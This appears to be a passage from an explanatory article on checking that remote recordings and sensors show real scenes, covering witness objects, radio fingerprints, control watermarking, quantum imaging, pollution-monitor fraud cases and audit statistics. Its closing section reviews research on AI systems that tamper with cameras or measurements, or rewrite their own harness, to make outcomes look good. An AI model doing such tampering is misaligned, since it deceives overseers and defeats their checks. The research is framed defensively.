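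The verifier prepares *witness objects*, measures them and gives them to the prover, who may open and examine them as much as he likes. The prover needs neither a trustworthy sensor nor a secret key.

The distance proof could show whether the warehouse door is shut. The inspector would fix one bead-filled block to the door and another to the frame, so that a laser beam can pass through both:

1. **Preparation.** Before fitting the blocks, she sets them at several distances from each other and shines the laser through them at random points and angles. The beads scatter the light into a speckled pattern, which she records in a secret list.
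2. **Challenge.** Later she picks an entry for the distance the blocks have when the door is shut, and sends the owner its point and angle.
3. **Response.** The owner aims a laser accordingly, photographs the pattern behind the second block and sends her the picture.
4. **Check.** She compares the picture with her list, accepts it if the two are similar enough, and deletes the entry so that nobody can reuse the answer.

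Rührmair and colleagues made five pairs of blocks and tested them at three distances with ten random challenges. Software reduced each pattern to a string of bits. Taking the blocks out and putting them back changed 8.7% of the bits on average, while changing the distance changed 36.3%.

The method is less sensitive than their conclusion suggests. They give a resolution of 0.13 micrometres, but their measurements show 130 micrometres for sideways movement and 5.45 millimetres for movement along the beam. A door that opens by a few millimetres might therefore go unnoticed.

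A more serious weakness is that the proof tests the blocks directly but the door only indirectly. The owner could unscrew both blocks, set them up on a bench at the right distance, and open the door. To prevent this, the inspector would need a fastening that ruins the blocks when somebody removes them. The proof also doesn't show where the blocks are. Rührmair and colleagues can infer the location only by assuming that the prover's surroundings are a closed system, which exchanges nothing physical with the outside.

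Their temperature proof uses a chip whose responses to challenges change with its temperature. They tested one chip between 27 and 75 °C in steps of 4 °C. At least 3.1% of its responses differed between any two temperatures, and at most 1.4% were unstable at a constant temperature. With 100 challenges, a false temperature could produce only three mismatches, compared with one from instability, which is too small a difference to be reliable. With 5,000 challenges, it would produce at least 155, compared with at most 70. This would expose someone who replays last week's temperature log, but not someone who keeps the chip in a refrigerator inside a warm warehouse.

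The proof of destruction works only for a specially made object. The researchers enclosed a silicone block in gelatin containing more beads. The prover first answers challenges to the whole object, then dissolves the gelatin in water and answers challenges to the block inside. In the experiment, the recovered block's patterns differed from the originals by 10.9% on average, compared with 35.7% while the gelatin was still on. Correct answers show that the prover dissolved the gelatin between the first challenge and the last response, provided nobody can copy the object or read the inner block through its coating.

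Rührmair and colleagues also sketched, but did not build, *public* virtual proofs, which would need no secret list. Anyone could simulate the witness object from published data, but only slowly, so a quick answer would have to come from the object itself.

### Fingerprinting a room with radio waves

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to a whole room. The method is meant to check that nuclear warheads stay in storage without relying on frequent visits or cameras, which a country may refuse to allow in its bunkers. According to the paper, existing agreements leave out non-deployed warheads, which make up 70% of the world's stockpile.

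The test room was a steel container 6 metres long and about 2 metres wide and high, with empty steel drums inside. A frame held two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors turned by motors. One antenna transmitted radio waves at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz, and the other measured how strongly each arrived. The waves bounced off the walls, drums and mirrors, so the 100 measurements formed a fingerprint of the room and its contents. Turning the mirrors produced a different fingerprint of the same room.

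A challenge consists of 20 mirror positions. On her only visit, the inspector installs the equipment, has the room sealed, and records the responses to a secret list of random challenges. From then on she sends challenges remotely, perhaps once a minute, and the owner has to reply promptly. She can mix in random challenges whose responses she doesn't know, because the owner can't tell which ones she can check.

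To measure sensitivity, the researchers put one drum on a sliding table. A shift of about 1 millimetre changed the responses by more than three standard deviations beyond their usual variation, and a shift of 7.5 millimetres changed them as much as removing the drum.

The researchers also repeated measurements over four weeks while temperature and humidity varied. Responses to the same challenge remained much more alike than responses to different challenges. This is encouraging, but four weeks is a short test for warheads that may stay in storage for years.

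At the warehouse, such a fingerprint could reveal goods leaving through the back wall, which the camera on the door would miss. But it would also change whenever a guard walked in or a pallet settled, so it suits only a room that nobody enters.

The owner might try to collect the answers before he touches the goods. Small turns of a mirror barely change the answer, so Tobisch and colleagues count only eight useful positions per mirror. With 20 mirrors, that still gives $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, challenges. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take about 15 billion years. Computing an answer instead with a full simulation of the radio waves would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, a thousand times more unknowns than in the largest such calculations at the time.

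Machine learning is a more realistic threat. The researchers trained neural networks on the room's responses, but with 16 or 20 mirrors, about a million examples were not enough to fool the verifier. They extrapolate that a 20-mirror setup would fail after about 11 million examples, or eight weeks of continuous measurement. The owner has the equipment in his building and can query it between the inspector's checks, so the prototype might protect a room for only about two months.

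More mirrors would help, since going from 16 to 20 raised the estimate from 3 million examples to 11 million. If that growth continued, 40 mirrors would last roughly eight years, but this extends an extrapolation far beyond 20 mirrors, and better learning methods could shorten the time.

The experiment shows that small movements in one container measurably change its fingerprint. The claim that nobody can copy or predict the fingerprint is still an assumption, though failed attempts to do so support it. Putting a screen in front of the camera or building a rough replica of the room would not defeat this check.

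This test would probably miss some deceptions. Radio waves at these frequencies don't go through steel, so if the owner could empty a closed drum from below without moving it, the fingerprint would probably stay the same. The owner might also drive the whole container to another town undetected if its contents were firmly strapped down, because the steel walls isolate the fingerprint from the container's surroundings.

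Tobisch and colleagues tested the system only indoors at their institute in Bochum, not in a working store. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes related work on a smaller scale, which combines radio measurements with an adjustable reflecting surface to detect tampering.

### Adding random changes to a plant

The operators of a power station or chemical works have a similar problem if an intruder takes over their sensors. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the abstract of a talk by the engineer Bruno Sinopoli, describes an intruder who records normal readings and replays them while disrupting the plant. If the plant was running steadily, the old readings look as normal as live ones.

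Sinopoli and his colleague Yilin Mo proposed *physical watermarking*, in which the operator adds a small random input to the plant's controls and looks for its effect in the readings. The IBM patent on time brackets had suggested something similar for a chemical plant's log. PyCRA instead switches off a sensor's own signal, without disturbing the plant.

Suppose the disputed goods have to stay cold and the inspector controls the chiller. Let $x_k$ be the room's deviation from the set temperature at step $k$:

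$$x_k = a\,x_{k-1} + u_k + w_k$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the previous deviation that remains, $u_k$ is her secret random change and $w_k$ is the effect of natural disturbances. She knows her own changes, so she can calculate their combined effect on the temperature, $m_k = a\,m_{k-1} + u_k$. Live readings should scatter around $m_k$, while an old recording is unrelated to it.

Suppose $a = 0.8$, the thermometer is exact, and natural disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Without a watermark, the temperature has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{1-0.8^2}$, or 0.5 °C. Her changes are independent of the disturbances, so if they are equally large, they double the variance and raise the standard deviation to about 0.71 °C.

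Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, give a test for this situation. For a single reading $y$, the score is

$$g = \frac{(y-m)^2}{W} - \frac{y^2}{W+V}$$

where $W$ is the natural variance and $V$ is the variance that the watermark adds. Here both are 0.25. Suppose the watermark should have raised the temperature by 0.8 °C. A live reading of 0.9 scores −1.58, while a replayed reading of −0.3 scores 4.66. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

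A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the temperature less steady. Liu and colleagues measure the strength of detection by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here is the average logarithm of the factor by which one reading favours a replay when a replay is under way. With $\rho = V/W$, it equals

$$\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\rho)$$

If the only loss that matters is the increase in the average squared deviation, the example gives:

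| Size of random changes | Typical temperature deviation | Increase in squared deviation | Evidence per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 °C | 0% | 0 |
| 0.15 °C | 0.56 °C | 25% | 0.14 |
| 0.30 °C | 0.71 °C | 100% | 0.65 |
| 0.60 °C | 1.12 °C | 400% | 3.20 |

Ten readings far enough apart to be nearly independent would typically favour a replay by a factor of about 4 with the weakest watermark and nearly 700 with the middle one. The inspector can use a weak watermark and collect more readings if she has time, but she has to accept a less steady temperature if the goods could spoil or disappear within minutes.

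The calculation assumes that the intruder only repeats old readings. If he also knew the random changes and the value of $a$, he could calculate $m_k$ himself and add it to the recording, with one multiplication and two additions per step. This would be live rendering of a very simple scene. The warehouse owner could do it easily if he ran the chiller, so the inspector would have to control the chiller herself and keep her changes secret.

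*Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, shows that an operator who only watches the readings, without making random changes, can miss an intruder who knows how the plant works and has access to some of its inputs and outputs. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that when the operator does make random changes, under certain conditions, even sensors that all collude can stay undetected only if the distortion they add has a long-run average power of zero. But a brief distortion contributes nothing to a long-run average, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the operator will notice one.

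Later designs try to reduce the loss of control performance or the preparation required. Liu and colleagues' algorithm learns the plant's behaviour while the plant runs. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together, and *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the watermark from randomly delayed estimates of the plant's state. The evidence from Liu's team and from *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) consists of mathematical proofs and simulations, with no trial on a real plant.

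In the cold store, a watermark would expose replayed readings and a thermometer that the owner had moved to an ordinary refrigerator. It might also reveal that the goods were gone, because an empty room warms and cools faster. The owner could hide their removal by replacing them with enough bottled water to store the same amount of heat.

### Photons that a forger cannot copy

A plant's response may be simple enough for an opponent to compute, but an opponent can't reliably read a challenge based on quantum physics. In *Quantum-Secured Imaging*, Malik, Magaña-Loaiza and Boyd (2012) used such a challenge to protect an imaging system that lights up its target with a laser. They were concerned with targets that intercept a radar or laser signal and send back a false one.

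The protection comes from *polarisation*, the direction in which light vibrates. The system sends out very faint pulses, each with a polarisation chosen at random from horizontal, vertical and two diagonals. It builds the picture from the positions of the returning photons and checks whether each photon still has the polarisation it started with.

An opponent who wants to show a different picture has to measure each photon and send a replacement. He can distinguish horizontal from vertical polarization, or one diagonal from the other, but not both for the same photon. Half the time he chooses the wrong measurement, and his replacement then has an even chance of failing the check. Intercepting and resending every photon therefore produces an error rate of about $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 25\%$.

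In the laboratory, the target was a mirror shaped like a stealth aircraft. The team combined 10,000 exposures with about one detected photon each and found an error rate of 0.84%, which they attribute to imperfect optics. They then simulated an opponent who sent back a picture of a bird using only horizontally polarised photons. The false picture was clear, but the error rate was 50.44%. This rate was double the minimum because the opponent did not try to measure the polarisation.

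Malik and colleagues treat an image as secure if its error rate is below 25%. That threshold is too high if the opponent changes only part of the image, because replacing a tenth of the photons would produce an overall error rate of only about 3%. The verifier should therefore compare the error rate with the usual 0.84% and examine each area separately. *Security against jamming and noise exclusion in imaging* (2016) describes how to detect and remove the jammed part of an image.

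The 25% figure follows from quantum mechanics, but only for single photons that the opponent measures and replaces. Laser pulses with an average of one photon contain two or more about a quarter of the time. Malik and colleagues concede that an opponent could split off the extra photons and use them to learn the polarisation. As a defence, they suggest varying the strength of the pulses with decoy states, as is already done in quantum cryptography. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system with decoy states, described in *Proof-of-principle experimental demonstration of quantum secure imaging based on quantum key distribution*, but it too is a laboratory demonstration.

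The method would detect a screen that emits its own light instead of returning the original photons. A cardboard aircraft with a reflective coating would pass, because it returns those photons unchanged. A set of mirrors that guides the photons to a real aircraft elsewhere and back might also pass, if it preserves their polarisation. This detour takes longer, so the system would need to time the photons to detect it.

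The warehouse door would be a poor target. Matt paint partly scrambles the polarisation of the light it scatters, which would raise the error rate even without an opponent. Room lighting would also swamp such faint pulses unless the equipment filtered it out.

### Trusting the first measurement

The radio fingerprint shows that a room has not changed since the inspector's visit. If the owner had already replaced the goods with crates of bricks, the fingerprint would still match as long as the bricks stayed in place. The inspector therefore has to open the crates and identify the goods before anybody seals the room. A virtual proof has the same limitation, since a witness block on the wrong door still returns the correct responses.

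She also has to keep the owner from preparing a copy in advance or learning her list. To prevent advance copying, Tobisch and colleagues suggest making unique objects shortly before the visit's measurements begin, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil left in the room. The secret list is harder to protect because she records it in the owner's building, where he may have hidden receivers or tampered with the equipment. If he copies the list, he can look up every answer she will check.

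The visit may also take some time. One checkable challenge a minute for a year requires 525,600 entries, which take about 58 hours to record at 0.4 seconds each. If only one challenge in ten has a known answer, the recording takes about six hours.

A judge who wasn't there has to trust the inspector's list. As with the lamp's code, the inspector can publish hashes of the entries beforehand and reveal each entry after use. This doesn't prove that she measured them honestly, so the owner and the buyer may each want a representative present when she takes the measurements.

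Watermarking also requires genuine readings from the start, because an algorithm that learns the plant's behaviour from readings supplied by an intruder will learn the wrong behaviour. Quantum-secured imaging needs no secret record of the target's earlier responses, but the user still has to know what the real target looks like.

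## Estimating what it costs to stage a scene that passes

Staging a scene for a pollution monitor can cost almost nothing. In early 2016, staff of a district environmental bureau in Xi'an, China, repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling machines of a state air-monitoring station. The instruments then measured air that had passed through the cotton. Every hour the station sent these readings to the national monitoring centre, which published them live.

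InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises the court case. The environment ministry had hired an outside company to maintain the station and barred everyone else. One of the defendants got hold of a key and memorised the password when the station moved to a new roof. On 5 March the national centre noticed unusually low readings during an audit. Two of the defendant's colleagues went in on 7 and 9 March to delete surveillance footage. In June 2017 a court sentenced him to 22 months in prison and four others to between 15 and 19 months.

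The court relied partly on readings from neighbouring stations. On the evening of 5 March, the station's reading for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, fell by 41% in three hours while readings nearby rose by 14% on average. The next afternoon, its reading more than doubled in an hour while the others barely changed. The abnormal PM10 readings cover about 150 hours, roughly a third of the time between 18 February and 6 March, so even this crude method didn't have to run continuously.

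### Other cases around pollution monitors

One convicted official told the court that he was under "immense pressure" because performance reviews depended on pollution readings (Caixin Global, *Seven imprisoned for stuffing cotton into air pollution monitors to skew readings*, 2017). Two officials from another district of Xi'an received sentences of 17 and 19 months for a similar scheme (Caixin Global, *Court papers reveal how officials faked Xian air pollution readings*, 2018). In May 2018 a court in Shanxi province sentenced five people, including the former head of environmental protection in the city of Linfen, to between six months and two years for tampering with air monitors and falsifying data (Zou, *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, 2018).

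Putting cotton in a sampling machine falls between staging and tampering with the device. Spraying water into the surrounding air is closer to pure staging, and it brought lighter punishments. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) describes cases at nine stations in seven cities over two winter months. Some of the officials responsible lost their posts or rank, and others received warnings. *Officials blasted for literally watering down bad air data* (Li, 2018) reports that, after one such case, the ministry admitted that punishments for interfering with monitors had not been effective. China Daily (2020) later quoted the environment minister as calling the trick pointless, because extra humidity may increase the concentration of fine particles.

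Water monitors can be deceived in the same way. Officials at a river station in Hunan province reportedly placed the sensors in bottled water, according to The Source's *Fake data on water investigated in China*. The ministry promised serious punishment. It also accused a wastewater company in Huzhou of repeatedly adding a chemical where its monitor took samples. Sixth Tone's *Wastewater Treatment Company Suspected of ‘Polluting Environment’* explains that the chemical masks one measure of pollution without treating the pollutants.

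The ministry responded by taking control of the national air stations from local governments. China Daily (2020) reported that by 2020 each of the 1,436 stations had four cameras and an alarm for unauthorised entry. These changes make it harder to reach the instruments, but an entry alarm doesn't detect a water truck in the street.

### Posing for the photographs

Many measurements come from testing firms that companies hire to collect soil or water, rather than from fixed stations, and regulators ask for photographs of the work. In 2026 an undercover reporter for the Chinese state broadcaster took a job as a sampler at one of these firms. CCTV Finance's *央视曝光环境监测采样员全程造假，数据靠现编* (2026) reports that the crew at an oil and gas field dug with metal tools, which the national standard forbids when the laboratory will test for metals, and brought a bamboo knife only for the pictures. Their hole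 was about 20 cm deep, but they photographed it from an angle that made it look like a deep borehole. They also stuck a soil meter in the ground without switching it on and made up the readings.

Samplers at another firm posed at monitoring wells in seven villages but took no groundwater. Southern Metropolis Daily's *表演式采样、伪造数据？* (2026) reports that they used drinking water from a villager's home instead, and that the firm certified every sample as acceptable.

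A trustworthy camera would have signed all these photographs, because they showed real people at the right wells at the right time. Wu (2026) argues in *环境监测成“剧本化表演”？* that forgers specialised in posing because regulators demanded photographs. Yi (2026) adds in *“环保哨兵”沦为“污染帮凶”* that staff checked every picture afterwards to make sure the procedure looked correct.

China's Ecological and Environmental Code, in force since 15 August 2026, explicitly prohibits staging by altering monitoring conditions or substituting samples, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The ministry announced a new national campaign in September. In an earlier campaign, authorities punished 1,968 testing firms between October 2022 and December 2024 and sent 167 cases for criminal prosecution, Southern Metropolis Daily reports. Nobody knows how many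 firms cheated undetected, so these figures don't give the chance of being caught.

### Which checks affect which deceptions

We assume the camera or other sensor is trustworthy and each check gets a usable signal. "Costlier" means the deception can still succeed but needs extra equipment, work or luck.

| Check | Replay | Live rendering | Relay | Staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time token in the metadata | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
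| Mains trace compared with the grid log | costlier | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| Secret code in the light on the scene | stopped | costlier | costlier | unaffected |
| Fast light code with a 2 ms deadline | stopped | costlier | costlier | unaffected |
| Depth sensor | costlier | costlier | costlier | unaffected |
| Sensors that belong to rivals | costlier | costlier | costlier | costlier |
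| Radio fingerprint of a sealed room | stopped | costlier | unaffected | costlier |
| Secret changes to a plant's controls | stopped | costlier | costlier | costlier |
| Unannounced visit | costlier | costlier | costlier | costlier |

In the mains row, any relay is assumed to come from the same grid. In the radio row, a relay means driving the sealed container away with its contents strapped down, which leaves the fingerprint intact.

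Nothing in the table stops staging outright, and the light and timing checks don't affect it. To make staging more expensive, the inspector has to test the object itself, involve people the owner doesn't control, or turn up in person. How much these measures help depends on what the owner has to spend and what he stands to gain.

### A cost model

Someone who stages scenes at $N$ sites for $T$ hours each can expect a total cost of

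$$C = E + N\,(S + hT + pF)$$

Here $E$ is the one-off cost of designing the deception and buying equipment that works at every site. $S$ is the cost of setting it up at one site, $h$ is the cost of keeping it going for an hour, $p$ is the chance of getting caught at a given site, and $F$ is the penalty. If the deception is worth $G$ per site, it pays when

$$G > \frac{E}{N} + S + hT + pF$$

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company wants the pollution station beside its factory to report clean air for a year. Designing the staging costs \$20,000, each installation costs \$5,000, and running it costs \$2 an hour, or \$17,520 for the year's 8,760 hours. The penalty for getting caught is \$300,000. Auditors visit 10 of the country's 200 stations at random once a year and recognise any staging they see, so the company has a 5% chance of getting caught and an expected penalty of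 \$15,000. The false readings save the company \$100,000 in pollution controls.

The regulator could respond with a check that requires another \$200,000 of equipment to defeat, or one that forces the company to keep a person on site at \$20 an hour. It could also hold the audits every month. A station's chance of escaping all 12 rounds in a year is $0.95^{12}$, so the chance of getting caught rises to 46%.

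| Regulator's measure | Cost per station, 1 station staged | Cost per station, 40 stations staged |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$58,000 | \$38,000 |
| Check that takes \$200,000 of equipment to defeat | \$258,000 | \$43,000 |
| Check that requires a person on site | \$233,000 | \$213,000 |
| Monthly audits | \$180,000 | \$161,000 |

Without a new measure, cheating is profitable. The expensive check deters a company with one station, but it adds only \$5,000 per station to the costs of someone who stages 40, because the same equipment works for all of them. A forger might also sell the design to others. Costs that recur at every site are therefore better at deterring widespread cheating. A radio fingerprint imposes such a cost because copying one room's fingerprint doesn't help the forger copy the next.

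The hourly cost is less dependable. If the company needs to hide only 150 bad hours, as in Xi'an, paying someone on site costs \$3,000 instead of \$175,200. Challenges at unpredictable times would keep this cost high because the staging would have to be ready all year.

A fine, like an equipment cost, can deter less when it is spread over many offences. Yi reports that some Chinese testing firms take jobs for as little as 10,000 yuan and guarantee a pass. Under the 2026 rules, a firm that falsifies data pays between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million in serious cases. If a firm fakes one report for 10,000 yuan, the expected ordinary fine exceeds its fee once the chance of getting caught is above 2% to 10%, depending on the size of the fine. But one firm in Chongqing issued 167 false reports over more than two years and took in about 640,000 yuan, or roughly 3,800 yuan a report.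 A single fine of 500,000 yuan would have come to about 3,000 yuan a report, so the firm would have taken in more than it paid even if it had been certain to get caught.

That calculation leaves out the cost of producing the reports and the other penalties. Authorities can ban a firm from the business, and courts can confiscate its earnings. It is harder to put a money value on prison sentences, such as the suspended sentences of seven months that three people received in the Chongqing case.

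For a real site, the regulator could estimate $E$, $S$ and $h$ by hiring a team to defeat the checks and recording what it spends. If the team succeeds for \$30,000, staging costs at most that much, and somebody else may find a cheaper way. If the team fails, the regulator learns much less, because the team may have missed the trick a forger would use.

### Surprise audits

Now suppose that companies have staged 40 of the 200 stations and auditors visit 10 at random without visiting any twice. The chance that all 10 are honest is

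$$\frac{160}{200}\times\frac{159}{199}\times\cdots\times\frac{151}{191} \approx 0.10$$

The auditors therefore find at least one staged station with a probability of about 90%. If staging is rarer, they need many more visits:

| Staged stations out of 200 | Chance of finding one in 10 visits | Chance of finding one in 30 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 41% | 81% |
| 4 | 19% | 48% |
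| 1 | 5% | 15% |

A small sample can show that cheating is common, but it is poor at showing that a particular station is honest. It also deters a large scheme more than a small one. If 40 separate companies each stage one station, each company faces a 5% risk of being caught per round. A single company that stages all 40 faces a 90% risk of losing everything if the discovery of one station leads auditors to the rest. With the invented penalty, its expected loss is \$270,000 a station instead of \$15,000.

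These percentages assume that auditors recognise staging whenever they visit. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the 40 falls from 90% to about two in three. Advance warning is equally damaging. An auditor who has to phone ahead for a key may find nothing, because somebody can pull cotton out of an intake in a minute, though a replica steel door takes longer to remove.

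The choice of stations also has to be unpredictable. The auditors could publish a numbered list of stations and use a fresh beacon value to pick from it, which would prove that they hadn't skipped a station as a favor. But the companies would then learn the choice when the auditors did. If the auditors combined the beacon value with a secret, as with the inspector's lamp code, the choice would stay private until the visits were over.

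Auditors can cheaply choose additional stations to visit by comparing each station's readings with those of its neighbours. The Xi'an readings stood out because they fell by 41% while others rose. A forger who lowered every reading by 10% would be much harder to notice, so auditors still need to visit some stations at random.

Yi recommends surprise inspections, cross-checks and *blind samples*, which contain a known amount of a substance but look like ordinary samples to the laboratory. A blind sample can catch a laboratory that invents its results, but it wouldn't catch the samplers who took drinking water from a house, because an honest laboratory would have analysed that water correctly. To test the samplers, an inspector could secretly add a harmless tracer to the well, since water from the house would not contain it.

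### When most alarms are false

Automatic checks can examine far more recordings than auditors can visit, but even a low false-alarm rate then produces many mistakes. Wyton and Rehman's comparison of recordings with their grids raised no false alarm in 91 genuine recordings. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of getting 91 correct results in a row is $(1-f)^{91}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

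$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/91} \approx 3.2\%$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm in such a test more than 95% of the time.

Suppose the check really does have a false-alarm rate of 3.2% and catches every staged recording. If one recording in 1,000 is staged, then 100,000 recordings contain 100 staged ones and 99,900 genuine ones. The check raises 100 correct alarms and about 3,200 false ones, so only 3% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of recordings are staged and the check catches a fraction $d$ of them, the share of correct alarms is

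$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

The same check would be far more useful among the 200 stations. With 40 of them staged, $\pi$ is 20% and about 88% of alarms would be correct. The chance that an alarm is correct therefore depends as much on how common staging is as on the check.

If one recording in 1,000 is staged, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. To support a claim of a rate that low, a tester would need about 3,000 genuine recordings with no false alarms. These should come from many cameras and places, because a tester could learn little about other rooms from 3,000 clips recorded in one.

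A second check can also reduce false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 3.2% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, both would flag about 0.1% of genuine recordings, and about half of the double alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is usually false may still justify a visit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a visit costs \$1,000 and missing a staged recording costs \$100,000. A visit is then worthwhile whenever the chance of staging exceeds 1%, and a single alarm raises that chance to 3%. The inspector should therefore visit, but a 3% chance is far too low to justify a fine. She can use a low threshold for visits and require much stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

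### What to do about a missing signal

The check can also give no result, because the signal is absent or unreadable. How strongly this suggests staging depends on how often genuine recordings lack the signal too. Wyton and Rehman got no usable mains trace from about 62% of their sound recordings. If 80% of staged recordings also lacked one (an invented figure), a missing trace would be only 1.3 times as likely in a staged recording as in a genuine one, and would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of staging to 1.3 in 1,000.

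The inspector's own lamp is different because she can choose its strength and test it on site. If its code is readable in 99% of genuine recordings, and the same 80% of staged ones lack it, a missing code is 80 times as likely in a staged recording. A missing code then raises the chance of staging from 1 in 1,000 to about 74 in 1,000, well above the level that would justify a visit.

This calculation assumes that signals go missing by accident. If the inspector always excuses the gaps, the owner will make the signal go missing whenever he has something to hide. Any allowance gives him time he can use, as with the security camera that tolerated three unreadable codes. A station that is allowed to lose 2% of its hours can be silent for 175 hours a year, more than the 150 hours of abnormal PM10 readings in Xi'an.

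The inspector should therefore record a missing signal as "not verified", which is neither a pass nor evidence of guilt, and repeat the test soon. She should also check when the gaps occur. Random faults should be spread over good and bad days, so she should visit any monitor that fails mainly when nearby monitors report smog. A regulator can remove much of the owner's temptation to stop reporting by filling each gap with the neighbouring stations' readings or a deliberately high value. Missing warehouse footage can't be filled in this way, but the contract could require the owner to open the door for an inspection whenever the camera has been out of action for more than an hour.

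### The same problem with an AI in the owner's place

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Replacing the diamond with a fake, or tampering with the camera, can look as good as protecting it. They think installing many independent sensors is sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that deceives them all. They would rather train the system to report what it knows about events the camera doesn't show. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes testing whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. To measure progress, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets in which every measurement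 can look good even though the desired outcome didn't happen. In one, short programs may steal a diamond from a simulated vault and falsify the readings. Four detection methods beat the simple baselines on that dataset, but the paper contradicts itself on whether they came close to a model trained on the true answers. On a more realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method improved much on the baselines. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) suggests using a monitor that needs little computation, with a low threshold, and confirming its alarms with a method that needs more, much as an inspector might use alarms to choose her visits. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines AI agents that rewrite the code around them, where tampering can survive into later versions and build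 up.
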